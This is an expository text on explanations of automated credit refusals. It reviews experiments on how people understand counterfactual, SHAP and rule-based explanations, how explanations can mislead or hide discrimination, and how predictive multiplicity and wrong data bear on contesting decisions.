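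## What people understand from each kind of explanation

The applicant can catch a misread date only if she notices that the lender's figure differs from her own. Experiments can show how often people manage this, but researchers who design explanations rarely run them. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, only 21 percent of which included any test on people.

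Different experiments measure whether people who read an explanation feel well informed, correctly predict how the system would treat somebody else, notice when a decision is wrong, or work out what to do next. People often do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Predicting what the system will decide

Warren and colleagues asked 127 online participants to try an app that judged whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit. In each of 40 practice cases, participants guessed the app's verdict and then saw the right answer. One group also saw a counterfactual (for example, John would have been under the limit with 3 units of alcohol instead of 4). Another group saw a single cause (John was over the limit because he drank 4 units), and a control group saw only the verdict. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback.

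Across both sets of cases, the counterfactual group answered 63.6 percent of questions correctly, the single-cause group 61.4 percent and the control group 59 percent. Always answering "over the limit" would have scored 50 percent. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant, and it was about two extra correct answers in 40. A single-cause explanation resembles a principal reason in a US credit notice, so a counterfactual letter may be only slightly better than a notice at teaching people how a model behaves.

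Participants did better on features with two values, such as a full or empty stomach, than on weight or drinking time. With practice, they improved only on the two-valued features. If this carries over to credit, our applicant would grasp the twelve-month rule more easily than the effect of her debt.

A full rule can help more, provided it is short. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 people guessed what price a model would predict for flats in New York. Everyone saw the same flats and, for ordinary flats, the same predictions. But the model used either two features or eight, and only some participants saw the weight it gave each one.

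The people who saw the two-feature model's weights predicted its prices best. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. A second experiment with 750 people gave the same result. Most readers could probably use our lender's three-feature formula, but a printed scorecard with dozens of features might not help them.

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) is one of the few direct comparisons of full rules, Shapley values and counterfactuals. In its preliminary results, full rules and Shapley values significantly improved people's understanding compared with no explanation. Counterfactuals did not, and they made people worse at generalising from one decision to others. This fits what Günther and colleagues proved about bare counterfactuals.

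One remedy is to state a range for each feature, as the explanation card did for our applicant. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*. They asked 236 online workers to estimate Dutch house prices with a model's help. One group saw SHAP values, another saw a single counterfactual house, and a third saw counterfactuals with a range for each feature. A control group saw only the model's price.

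Only the group with ranges came significantly closer to the true prices than the control group. The differences between the three kinds of explanation weren't significant, though Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are clearly superior. The result also may not reflect understanding. Participants could see the model's price and tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, so anyone who simply relied more on the model would have done better. When participants later had to predict the model's price before seeing it, no group did significantly better than another.

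### Spotting a mistake

The largest of these experiments concerns credit. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, tested 8,860 British adults. Participants imagined being the applicant in five invented cases and decided whether to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision. They knew that the algorithm could make errors, and they earned money for correct answers. Two decisions were right and three were wrongful refusals:

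- The lender's data showed a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have.
- The algorithm looked only at debt collection accounts and ignored everything else, including an income of £180,000.
- The algorithm failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

Each participant saw one of four explanations. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, with its source and the average for past applicants, but not how the algorithm used it. Another showed only the features the algorithm used, with their importance and direction. A third combined elements of both, and the last added the exact rule.

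| | Data list | Features and importance | Combination | Combination plus exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the wrong data | 92% | +2 points | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged reliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | **−18** |
| Challenged the failure to consider relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | **−20** |
| Judged correctly, all five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | **+6** | +4 | +4 |

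People who learned more about how the algorithm worked became more confident but judged its decisions less accurately. Over 90 percent of people in every group accepted the correct refusal, so the data list didn't just make people challenge every decision.

Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see the lender's logic check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether it makes sense. They didn't design the experiment to test this idea, but it fits the results. If our lender printed its formula, the applicant could confirm that 60 − 40 + 0 is 20 and might never ask whether it is reasonable to penalise a payment she missed because of illness. Someone who accepts a decision that follows the stated rule has made a sensible judgement, but about a slightly different question. The researchers also used their own simplified model of who would miss payments to decide which refusals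 counted as wrong.

The high success rate with wrong data is an encouraging sign that people could contest decisions, but the rate would probably be lower in real life. Participants had the true details and the lender's data on the same screen, while our applicant would have to remember when she missed a payment or look it up. The experiment also had no group that saw counterfactuals.

Seeing how a model works can also distract people who use it to make their own decisions, as caseworkers do. In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, a model overpriced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Participants who could see this weight gave estimates closer to the inflated price than those who couldn't.

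Two changes helped. In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out which flats were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. The weights had therefore probably given people too much information, which made them overlook the unusual number of bathrooms.

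### Working out what to change

An applicant who wants a loan next year has to infer what a change in her circumstances would do. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people can tell which inferences an explanation supports. They showed 200 British participants four explanations of models that predicted the risk of chronic disease:

- the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree
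- a chart of how the prediction changes as two features vary
- a counterfactual
- a bar chart of each feature's importance to the model as a whole

Participants judged statements about each explanation as true, false or impossible to infer. They understood the two charts better than the counterfactual or the full model, but they also drew more unsupported conclusions from the charts. For example, the bar chart showed how much body-mass index mattered but not in which direction, so nobody could tell from it whether a higher index would raise the predicted risk.

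Some participants may have used general knowledge, since a high body-mass index raises the risk of diabetes. Readers of a US credit notice also have to rely on general knowledge. The ranking of the four explanations is also somewhat uncertain, because each came with its own statements and some statements may have been harder than others.

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* has a similar result for feature attributions. Participants wrongly thought they knew enough to change a feature and get the outcome they wanted.

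People who answer correctly in a study may still make poor decisions about their own lives. The participants in the studies by Xuan, Warren, Röber and Belton and their colleagues came from online panels, and none had a real loan at stake. A refused applicant has more reason to read carefully, and she knows her own circumstances, such as needing her car for work. But she gets only one letter, whereas Warren's participants practised on 40 cases.

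### Feeling informed

Ratings are a poor substitute for any of these tests. Warren's participants found counterfactuals more satisfying than single causes and trusted them more, although the groups shown each kind predicted the app's verdicts about equally well. Ratings also don't rank explanations consistently across studies. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), which used loan applications, people reported understanding counterfactuals less well than feature-based explanations.

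People's judgments of how well they understand an explanation also don't track their performance. In the preliminary 2021 study, people thought they understood full rules better than Shapley values but scored higher on tests about Shapley values. In Xuan's study, participants who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

People can also find an explanation confusing even when they do well with it. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) describes eight people who found SHAP's charts very confusing, with too many bars and numbers, although they had scored higher on one of the tasks. The charts were confusing partly because the software rescaled each one, drawing long bars even when every feature contributed very little. A lender could fix the scaling without changing the method.

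### What legal experts found missing

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked GDPR experts to judge explanations of an invented bank's credit refusals. Nine completed a questionnaire in the role of the bank's legal adviser, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. The bank's model was a random forest that predicted credit risk from German data.

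Every expert saw a SHAP chart for the whole model and two of three explanations for the individual customer. The three were a SHAP chart for that customer, a table of counterfactual applications from a tool called DiCE, and a pair of if-then rules from a tool called LORE. One rule gave the reasons for refusal and the other described a case that would have succeeded.

The experts mostly found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. One interviewee struggled with them despite having "read a paper or two". The experts objected to the chart of the whole model because it contained nothing about the customer. They wanted the personal SHAP chart to give more detail on individual features and to use plain text instead of a plot. They also wanted to know how DiCE had chosen its examples, and what would happen under LORE's rules if something else in the customer's life changed.

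A small majority of the experts thought the DiCE table would be good enough for a customer to contest the refusal, and one pointed out that customers could use it to check their data. But the experts generally thought that neither DiCE nor the personal SHAP chart would let a customer verify that the decision was lawful and fair.

Two interviewees argued strongly that the explanations lacked a justification. They wanted the bank to say why its way of deciding was acceptable, as well as how the model reached its result. One said that such explanations mostly leave out the arguments a person would want to make. An attribution shows our applicant that her payment record earned no points, but she would want to argue about whether twelve months is a reasonable period and whether illness should count. Another interviewee disagreed, saying that explanations are meant to help people understand causes,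 not to establish lawfulness.

Each expert judged two refusals, one of a customer the model had correctly rated as high-risk and one of a customer it had rated wrongly. Whether the rating was correct made no clear difference to their answers, perhaps because none of the methods shows whether a prediction is right.

The study is useful as a list of objections that a bank should expect, but we can't infer from it what lawyers in general think. The nine experts came from the researchers' own professional network, most were academics, and State and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions were leading.

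### Different readers

Several interviewees said that an explanation should depend on who receives it, and one doubted that an average user exists. They suggested combining text with pictures, and one proposed layers, with a short explanation at the top and more detail for those who want it. A layered explanation would suit a credit refusal, because the people who may have to deal with it need different information.

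The applicant needs her own figures, the points and the pass mark, in a form she can check against her records. Her adviser, who might be a debt counsellor or a lawyer, also needs the full rule and the lender's reasons for adopting it. Legal training doesn't help much in reading a SHAP chart, so the adviser's version should be in words too.

The caseworker who reviews the refusal has to decide whether to depart from the score. The experiments with flats suggest that she should form her own view before she sees the score, and that the system should flag anything unusual about the applicant. It should also show her what the model leaves out, such as savings or the reason for a missed payment.

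A court has to establish whether the lender applied the procedure it describes, and whether that procedure was lawful. The court can demand records and expert evidence, and under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling it may see trade secrets that the applicant can't. A letter is least useful to the supervisor, which needs access to the model and the records of many applicants so that it can run its own tests.

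## How an explanation can mislead

An explanation can mislead our refused applicant in three ways. The lender may tell her something false about its model, such as that it refused her for lack of savings. It may choose, from many true statements, one that suits the lender. Or it may choose a true statement fairly, and she may still draw a wrong conclusion from it. Checking the letter against the model would catch only the false statement.

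### False by accident

A lender can unintentionally send false explanations because post-hoc methods usually approximate. SHAP, for example, normally compares the applicant with a sample of other people, and a different sample can give a different answer. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran it five times on the same model and the same people, each time with a new sample of 100. On one large credit dataset, with a neural network as the model, the leading feature differed between two runs in 43 percent of comparisons. When two runs differ in this way, at most one can match the exact Shapley values. The problem varies a lot, however, and on the much smaller German credit dataset the usual leading feature stayed first at least 96 percent of the time.

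A lender can make explanations more consistent between runs by summarising the population in 100 typical profiles instead of drawing random samples, and on the large dataset this greatly reduced the variation. But when the model was a decision tree, the top three features differed markedly from those calculated with the full population in 89 percent of comparisons, against 6 percent for random samples. A regulator who tested only whether explanations were repeatable would prefer the typical profiles, even though they matched the full-population results less often.

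### Many true explanations

A lender that reran SHAP until it got a list of factors it liked would be choosing its explanation. Lenders also choose the explanation method, the baseline and the distance measure for counterfactuals.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They meant that the top features differed, or their order, or whether a feature counted for or against the person. The researchers turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest compares the top k features on two lists:

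feature agreement = number of features on both lists / k

The two main reasons for our applicant's refusal depend on whom she is compared with. They are her income and payment record when she is compared with all applicants, but her debt and income when she is compared with people who narrowly passed. The lists share one feature out of two, so feature agreement is 0.5. A stricter measure, which also requires the same rank, gives zero because income is first in one list and second in the other.

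Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on several kinds of data. For a neural network trained on COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the features in more or less opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on German credit data, which has 20 features to COMPAS's seven. But LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on images.

Newer results on credit are also mixed. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features for a credit model as a whole, but LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh in SHAP. The difference matters for a US notice, which usually lists no more than about four reasons. *XALIGN* (2026) found that several methods gave similar patterns for the main features in German credit data. It treats such agreement as stronger evidence about the model, but not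 as proof that what the model learned is correct. Agreement is weaker evidence if the developer trained the model to produce it, a practice that *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes.

When two methods disagree, both may be right. LIME would rank our applicant's debt above her income because it reports points per thousand euros. SHAP would rank her income first if it compared her with all applicants.

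In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues asked 25 researchers and practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. In about a third of the answers, participants cited the theory behind a method or how recent it was, and in another third they said one explanation matched their intuition better. Relying on intuition is risky, because an explanation that looks wrong may reveal a fault in the model. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, 12 had only personal rules of thumb or no way to resolve them.

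Testing an explanation doesn't always settle whether it is faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that three common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test checks whether the named features are enough to produce the result, and another checks whether the result changes without them. Take the earlier applicant who fails on both her score and her recent move. A letter that names only the move passes the first test, because the move alone would get her refused, but fails the second, because the lender would still have refused her for her score.

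Even an honest lender can leave out the most useful reason, because Shapley values split joint effects. In the paper's example, a short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 to a person's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally between the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. If the figure for credit use is wrong, correcting it would lower the score most, but the notice gives the person no reason to check it.

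### When the lender and the applicant want different things

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this freedom of choice makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for meeting legal duties. Developers who debug their own model want the most revealing explanation. But a lender that refuses someone a loan knows that she may use the explanation against it, so it has an incentive to send one she can't contest. She can't object that the lender picked the wrong reason, because there is no single true reason for a complicated model's output. The lender can do this without cheating, since it can defend its choice of method, settings, comparison group and model as reasonable.

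Their experiments show how much choice there is. With a common type of opaque model, each person in the German credit data had more than 100 different counterfactuals. On diabetes data, two models agreed on 94 percent of predictions, but the SHAP explanation of the same prediction could be quite different depending on which model the developer used.

The interests of lender and applicant overlap more than the argument suggests. Both gain from finding a wrong date in her file, because the lender wants customers who will repay. Their interests conflict when an honest answer would cost the lender money or expose it to a lawsuit, as with the lender that doesn't mention its 6 percent loan. Many lenders probably just want to comply cheaply. They have no reason to deceive the applicant or to look for the most useful explanation.

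Bordt and colleagues also worry that an explainer who deals with someone only once has little reason to be truthful. An applicant may get only one letter, but the lender sends thousands, and consumer organisations can collect them and look for patterns.

They are right that there is no unique way to divide a complicated model's output among its features. But the same is true of the toy formula, where the main reason can be income or debt, depending on the baseline. They expect much of their criticism not to apply to readable models, though they knew of no research that had tested this. The criticism would still apply if a lender with a readable model sent only a short list of reasons. The applicant is protected from selective reasons only if she also gets her figures, the rule and the pass mark. Some statements also leave the lender no room for interpretation, such as that its file gives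 six months since her last missed payment, or that an income of 40 would have been enough.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an outside examiner can check a lender's explanations only by running the model on data of her own choosing. Once she can do that, they say, she should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. This is convincing advice for a supervisor looking for discrimination, but it doesn't help our applicant, who can't run the model and still needs to see the date in her file.

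### Discrimination that the explanation doesn't show

Popoola and Sheppard cite research showing that people can manipulate post-hoc explanations to hide a model's use of a protected characteristic such as race. A lender's reassuring explanation is therefore poor evidence that its model is fair.

Discrimination can also stay hidden when nobody intends it. In the earlier example, late benefits cause people on public assistance to miss more payments than other borrowers who are equally able to repay. If 30 percent of them missed a payment in the past year, compared with 10 percent of other applicants, the twelve-month rule denies them 20 points three times as often.

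Everyone in that 30 percent could get an accurate letter saying that they lost the 20 points because of a recent missed payment. The letter can't mention public assistance, because the model has no such feature. The pattern appears only when somebody compares the two groups.

This also weakens the deterrent that Congress hoped for. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* points out that making lenders state their reasons mainly discourages them from directly discriminating on a protected characteristic. A lender that doesn't know about a proxy will write "months since last missed payment" in good faith.

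Comparing approval rates may not be enough either. Popoola and Sheppard describe two loan applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic and who both get the loan. The model penalises debt more heavily for one and rewards income more generously for the other. This doesn't change the outcome for these two, but it could for somebody with slightly more debt. Popoola and Sheppard argue that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model applies the same reasoning to different groups, because that requires causal assumptions that the data can't supply.

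### Trust that the explanation hasn't earned

Our applicant may take an accurate explanation as a sign that the decision was justified. Bordt and colleagues trained one model on breast cancer data, reaching 96 percent accuracy, and another of the same kind on randomly assigned diagnoses. The SHAP charts for the two models were hard to tell apart, although the second had no real pattern to learn. Someone who trusted the first model because its chart looked sensible would have had the same reason to trust the second.

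People sometimes respond to an explanation's form rather than its content. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask to go first at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60 percent of people agreed to a request with no reason. When the person added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93 percent agreed, about as many as when the person gave a real reason. With 20 pages to copy, the empty reason made no difference. A refused loan is more like the larger request, so applicants may read the explanation more critically.

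In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Malin Eiband and colleagues had thirty people use an app that gave advice on nutrition. Those who saw empty explanations reported about as much trust in the app as those who saw real ones, though the groups were very small.

ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, describes a much larger experiment, in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. Confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those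 who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

A general account of how an AI works gives someone little evidence about whether it got her own case right. Yet in the study, such an account lowered participants' intention to appeal almost as much as reasons for the recommendation did. The researchers attributed the gain in trust mainly to participants' feeling that the court respected them. A court or company could easily create that feeling with a standard paragraph. However, the participants were only imagining a ruling, and people who say they would appeal often don't.

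These results fit the warning in Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023). *The Case Against Explainability* lists four legal purposes of giving reasons: better decisions, due process, respect for human agency and more authority for the decision-maker. People tend to decide more carefully when they have to give reasons, but a program doesn't. The paper concludes that automated explanations serve only the last purpose well, and may do people more harm than good. This conclusion overlooks the lender's staff, who may choose a more careful model if they have to explain its decisions. It also undervalues a letter that lets the applicant spot a wrong date. But it is a fair criticism of explanations that contain nothing she can check.

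### When fewer appeals are a harm

A fall in appeals can be good or bad, depending on who stops appealing. Suppose a lender refuses 100 people, 90 rightly and 10 wrongly, and half of each group would appeal if they got no explanation. The other two rows give invented but plausible figures for two kinds of letter.

| What people receive | Wrongly refused people who appeal (of 10) | Correctly refused people who appeal (of 90) | Total appeals |
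|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| A general account of the system | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Their own data and points | 8 | 18 | 26 |

The general account discourages everyone equally from appealing, so one more error goes uncorrected. The personal letter reduces appeals even more but exposes more errors. An experiment that measures only the average intention to appeal can't distinguish these effects. To tell them apart, researchers have to include both right and wrong decisions, as the Financial Conduct Authority did. In its experiment, people who saw the lender's exact rule showed the harmful pattern, challenging fewer of the refusals that came from bad logic.

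More trust can also correct a prejudice. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that people think AI judges are less fair than human ones, apparently because they doubt that AI is as accurate and thorough. A hearing and more interpretable decisions narrowed the gap. Explanations that raise trust in an AI judge make people's view of it more accurate if it really is as accurate and thorough as a human one, but lead them to give up good appeals if it isn't.

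Accuracy may not be all that matters. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) finds that utilitarian, rights-based and relational theories of justice value contestation for different reasons. If appeals matter only because they correct errors, nobody loses much when people drop hopeless ones. But if people have a right to challenge decisions about them, a court that uses empty reassurance to talk them out of appealing wrongs them even when its ruling is correct. Someone who decides not to appeal after reading and checking the actual reasons has not been wronged in this way.

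The time and money a challenge takes also matter. A hopeless court appeal can take a lot of both for each side, so avoiding it is a real benefit. Asking a lender to recheck the date of a missed payment takes very little, so a letter that discourages our applicant from asking saves almost nothing and may lose her the loan.

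## Whether an explanation helps a person show that a decision was wrong

An applicant who asks a lender to recheck a date already suspects a particular mistake. Many people who are refused only feel that the decision was unfair, and they first have to find out whether it was wrong and in what sense. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) sets out what such a person would have to show.

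### What it means for a refusal to be wrong

A lender wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't observe this in advance, so it estimates each person's chance of repaying and sets a threshold, such as 80 percent. Its refusal of our applicant can then be wrong in several senses:

- **Wrong about her.** She would have repaid the loan.
- **Wrong given her data.** People with her true data repay often enough to meet the lender's threshold, but the lender had false data or its model underestimated their chances.
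- **Wrong somewhere nearby.** The lender would decide wrongly about someone with similar data, though perhaps not about her.

A person who is refused a loan can almost never prove that the refusal was wrong about her, because the lender never finds out whether she would have repaid. A refusal can also be wrong about someone even though the data justified it. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of an applicant who would have repaid because she later wins the lottery, although all the evidence pointed to default.

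This framework measures the lender's decision against the lender's own aims and threshold. It excludes complaints that the threshold is too strict or that the model discriminates. A lender therefore can't dismiss a well-supported claim without abandoning its own standard. This matters because people settle most such disputes by negotiation rather than in court.

### Explanations and common sense

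Legal scholars have hoped that people could detect errors by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that common sense is correct and ask what follows.

One common-sense rule is that very similar people should get the same decision. A counterfactual can reveal a violation. In German credit data, the researchers found an applicant whom their model refused a loan of 1,344, but would have approved if the person had asked for 38 more. That looks absurd, but it doesn't show which answer is wrong. The model may have been right to refuse the smaller loan and wrong to approve the larger one. Our lender's formula has a similar jump between 11 and 12 months without a missed payment. (Some jumps are justified, as when a lender treats people aged 17 and 18 differently because only the older one can legally sign.)

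The model in this example was also poor. It classified 68 percent of test cases correctly, but 70 percent of the people in the data were good risks, so approving everyone would have been more accurate. A careful lender's model should produce fewer such oddities.

Another rule is that asking for a larger loan shouldn't improve someone's chances. LIME gave the loan amount a positive slope for the same applicant, which violates this rule. If LIME's formula fits the model closely enough, the model's estimate must be wrong for somebody nearby. But every decision nearby may still be right. Suppose a person's true chance of repaying is 60 percent and the threshold for approval is 50 percent. The model's estimates near this person fall where they should rise, but they all stay above 50 percent, so the model correctly approves everyone nearby.

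People also believe that certain facts are enough to justify a decision. A method called Anchors, which the inventors of LIME published in 2018, looks for a short rule, called an anchor, that nearly always gives the model's decision for similar people who meet its conditions. A simpler model of the German data refused everyone who had a certain kind of checking account record and wanted a loan for more than 31 months. Suppose a loan officer believes that good savings justify a long loan. Ten people in the training data met both the officer's conditions and the anchor's, so if the officer is right, the model was wrong about them. The person who received the explanation may not be one of them. If she does meet the conditions of a sound rule for approval, her refusal was wrong, but she can show that from the rule and her own data, without the anchor.

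So these explanations show only that there is an error somewhere nearby, but that may still be useful. Huang and Grote distinguish enough evidence to start a review from enough to overturn a decision, and they ask only for the first. A refusal seems to deserve a review if the lender would have reversed it for 38 more, because the lender would have to withdraw one of its two answers. Freiesleben and colleagues would reply that most models are wrong somewhere, so the error is weak evidence about any one decision.

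### Wrong data

They propose three other kinds of evidence, and false data is the most convincing. Suppose our applicant's credit file counts a loan of 5,000 euros twice. Her true debt is 5, so she should have scored 60 − 20 = 40, and the lender should have approved her. The lender can't reply that its model might be wrong about people with a debt of 5, because it relies on that model every day.

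Some errors make no difference to the result. If her true debt were 7, she would score 32, and the lender would still refuse her. To tell whether an error is worth pursuing, she needs to see the figures in the lender's file and find out what result the model gives with the correct ones. She usually knows only the figures she entered herself, but errors can also come from outdated job details or from the public records of someone with the same name. Freiesleben and colleagues would show her the lender's figures and let her test a limited number of alternative inputs.

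### Equally good models that disagree

Suppose the lender's developers also had another model, equally accurate and with the same pass mark of 40:

score = 3 × income − 4 × debt, plus 10 if at least 12 months have passed since the last missed payment

Our applicant scores 90 − 40 + 0 = 50, so she would have got the loan if the lender had chosen this model. This is an example of predictive multiplicity, where comparably good models give the same person different decisions. Researchers call the set of comparably good models the Rashomon set. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) argued that people could use information about predictive multiplicity to challenge decisions.

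Such conflicts can be common. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that similarly accurate models gave conflicting predictions for up to about 50 percent of cases, though the figure was typically below 20 percent for a set of clothing images. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) found in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* that conflicts were more common among unusual people close to the decision boundary and among minority groups.

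Freiesleben and colleagues prove that conflict among comparable models sets a minimum on the chance that a randomly picked one is wrong about a person. Suppose the lender trains 100 comparable models, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. If she should get the loan, 70 are wrong, and if she shouldn't, 30 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about her.

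This doesn't mean that her refusal has a 30 percent chance of being wrong. If refusal is the right answer, the lender's model is one of the 70 that got it right. Most of the models also produced a refusal, which supports the lender. Freiesleben and colleagues say predictive multiplicity can be part of the evidence for reversing a decision, but by itself it seems to justify only reviewing the decision more closely.

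The result also depends on who chooses the models. Someone who tries enough models can find one that approves almost anybody, so Freiesleben and colleagues require the lender to pick at random from plausible models, without regard to the applicant's data.

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose reporting a figure for each person:

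conflict ratio = number of models in the minority / number of all models

Our applicant's ratio is 0.3, and the highest possible is 0.5. A few hundred models are often enough to estimate the ratio well, provided the developers vary both the training data and the models' settings. On COMPAS records, 500 models gave conflicting predictions for 48 percent of people, and a complete set of more than two million did so for 52 percent. A ratio of zero is only weak evidence that a decision was right, because the sample may have missed models with different predictions, or all the models may be wrong in the same way.

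What counts as comparable is debatable. In an experiment on US census data, Frohnapfel and colleagues included models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one, which was right 77.6 percent of the time. A lender could reasonably argue that a model ten points less accurate is not a real alternative.

They would give the ratio to the lender's staff, not the applicant, so that a human can examine the cases with a lot of conflict. They base this on the AI Act's requirements to document a system's performance for "specific persons", which don't apply to credit scoring until December 2027. They acknowledge that their proposal would require more of lenders than the Act does.

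### Whether the disagreement has to last

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) argues that when two equally accurate models disagree widely, at least one of them can be improved. Suppose model A predicted that 60 percent of a group of 1,000 past borrowers would repay, and model B predicted 80 percent. If 78 percent repaid, A was clearly wrong about this group, and raising its estimates for the group by 18 points makes it more accurate. The developers can then find another group on which the models disagree, and repeat the process until the models agree about almost everyone. Each correction reduces a model's error, so this ends fairly quickly.

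The procedure guarantees agreement, but the agreed prediction may still be wrong. It may also produce a model of a different type from the original two, which is a drawback for a lender that wants a simple formula. Lenders also can't learn whether people would repay without lending to them. If a lender refused everyone in the disputed group, it has no repayment records to settle the dispute.

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, tested practical versions of this idea and often brought disagreement close to zero while keeping the models competitively accurate. They note that the resulting predictions are harder to challenge than those of any single model, which is good if the predictions are better. But one optional step changes the recorded outcomes of past cases that the good models, on average, got badly wrong. A borrower who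 repaid despite strong predictions of default would be recorded as a defaulter, so an applicant who claims that the models misjudge people like her would lose some of her best evidence.

Roth and colleagues suggest that a decision-maker could send the few people still in dispute to a panel of experts, or use the most favourable prediction for them. Either option is practical only because there are so few of them. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) likewise argues that the institution should bear the burden of such doubts when a decision is punitive. The argument is weaker for loans, because approval also harms a borrower who can't repay. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) holds that choosing one of several good models isn't arbitrary under its definition, though it may be unfair for other reasons.

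### Evidence the model ignored

The remaining kind of evidence concerns facts the model doesn't use. Suppose people with our applicant's data repay 70 percent of the time, but those who also have large savings repay 90 percent of the time. If the lender requires an 80 percent chance of repayment, it was right to refuse her on the three features it used, but would be wrong to refuse her once it knows she has large savings. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the philosophical principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence.

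They also present a theorem that taking more evidence into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. The theorem holds if the threshold is 50 percent, but not in general. Suppose a lender approves anyone who is at least 80 percent likely to repay. It approves all 200 people in a group where 85 percent repay, and 30 of these decisions are wrong. New evidence then splits the group into 100 people of whom 95 percent repay and 100 of whom 75 percent repay. The lender now refuses the second 100, which results in 5 wrong approvals and 75 wrong refusals, or 80 wrong decisions instead of 30.

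The lender is still better off, because a threshold of 80 percent implies that a bad loan costs it four times as much as a lost customer. The total cost of its mistakes falls from the equivalent of 120 lost customers to 95. So the principle holds for the cost of mistakes but not for their number.

In practice, a lender rarely has statistics on the particular fact an applicant brings up. The applicant then has to argue that this fact changes her chances enough to alter the decision, and the lender has to judge whether it does. The lender should also remember that people volunteer the evidence that helps them and leave out the rest.

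### Queries of her own

Huang and Grote examine how counterfactuals perform when different things have gone wrong.

Counterfactuals are most useful for showing discrimination. If an employer's model would have given a woman an interview had she been a man, that alone may be enough to start a review, even if a smaller change would also have helped her. But an employer that tests one characteristic at a time can miss discrimination. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. There are three combinations of changes to test with two characteristics and 31 with five. These tests also reveal nothing if the model relies on a proxy for race or sex instead of taking them as inputs.

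A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about an unusual person. In one of their examples, a model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that his diet made the difference. The likely reason is that vegans often get too little iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual helps him show that the prediction is wrong only because he knows the likely reason for the pattern and how his disorder affects his iron levels.

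Counterfactuals reveal false data only by luck. Our applicant's file counts a loan twice, which a letter about debt would reveal but a letter about waiting six months would not. Huang and Grote say it is much easier to ask people directly whether their records are correct.

Their remedy is to let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. The applicant chooses the questions, so the lender can't select only convenient answers, and she can use facts about her life that the lender doesn't know. The limit protects other people's privacy and makes it harder to reconstruct the model.

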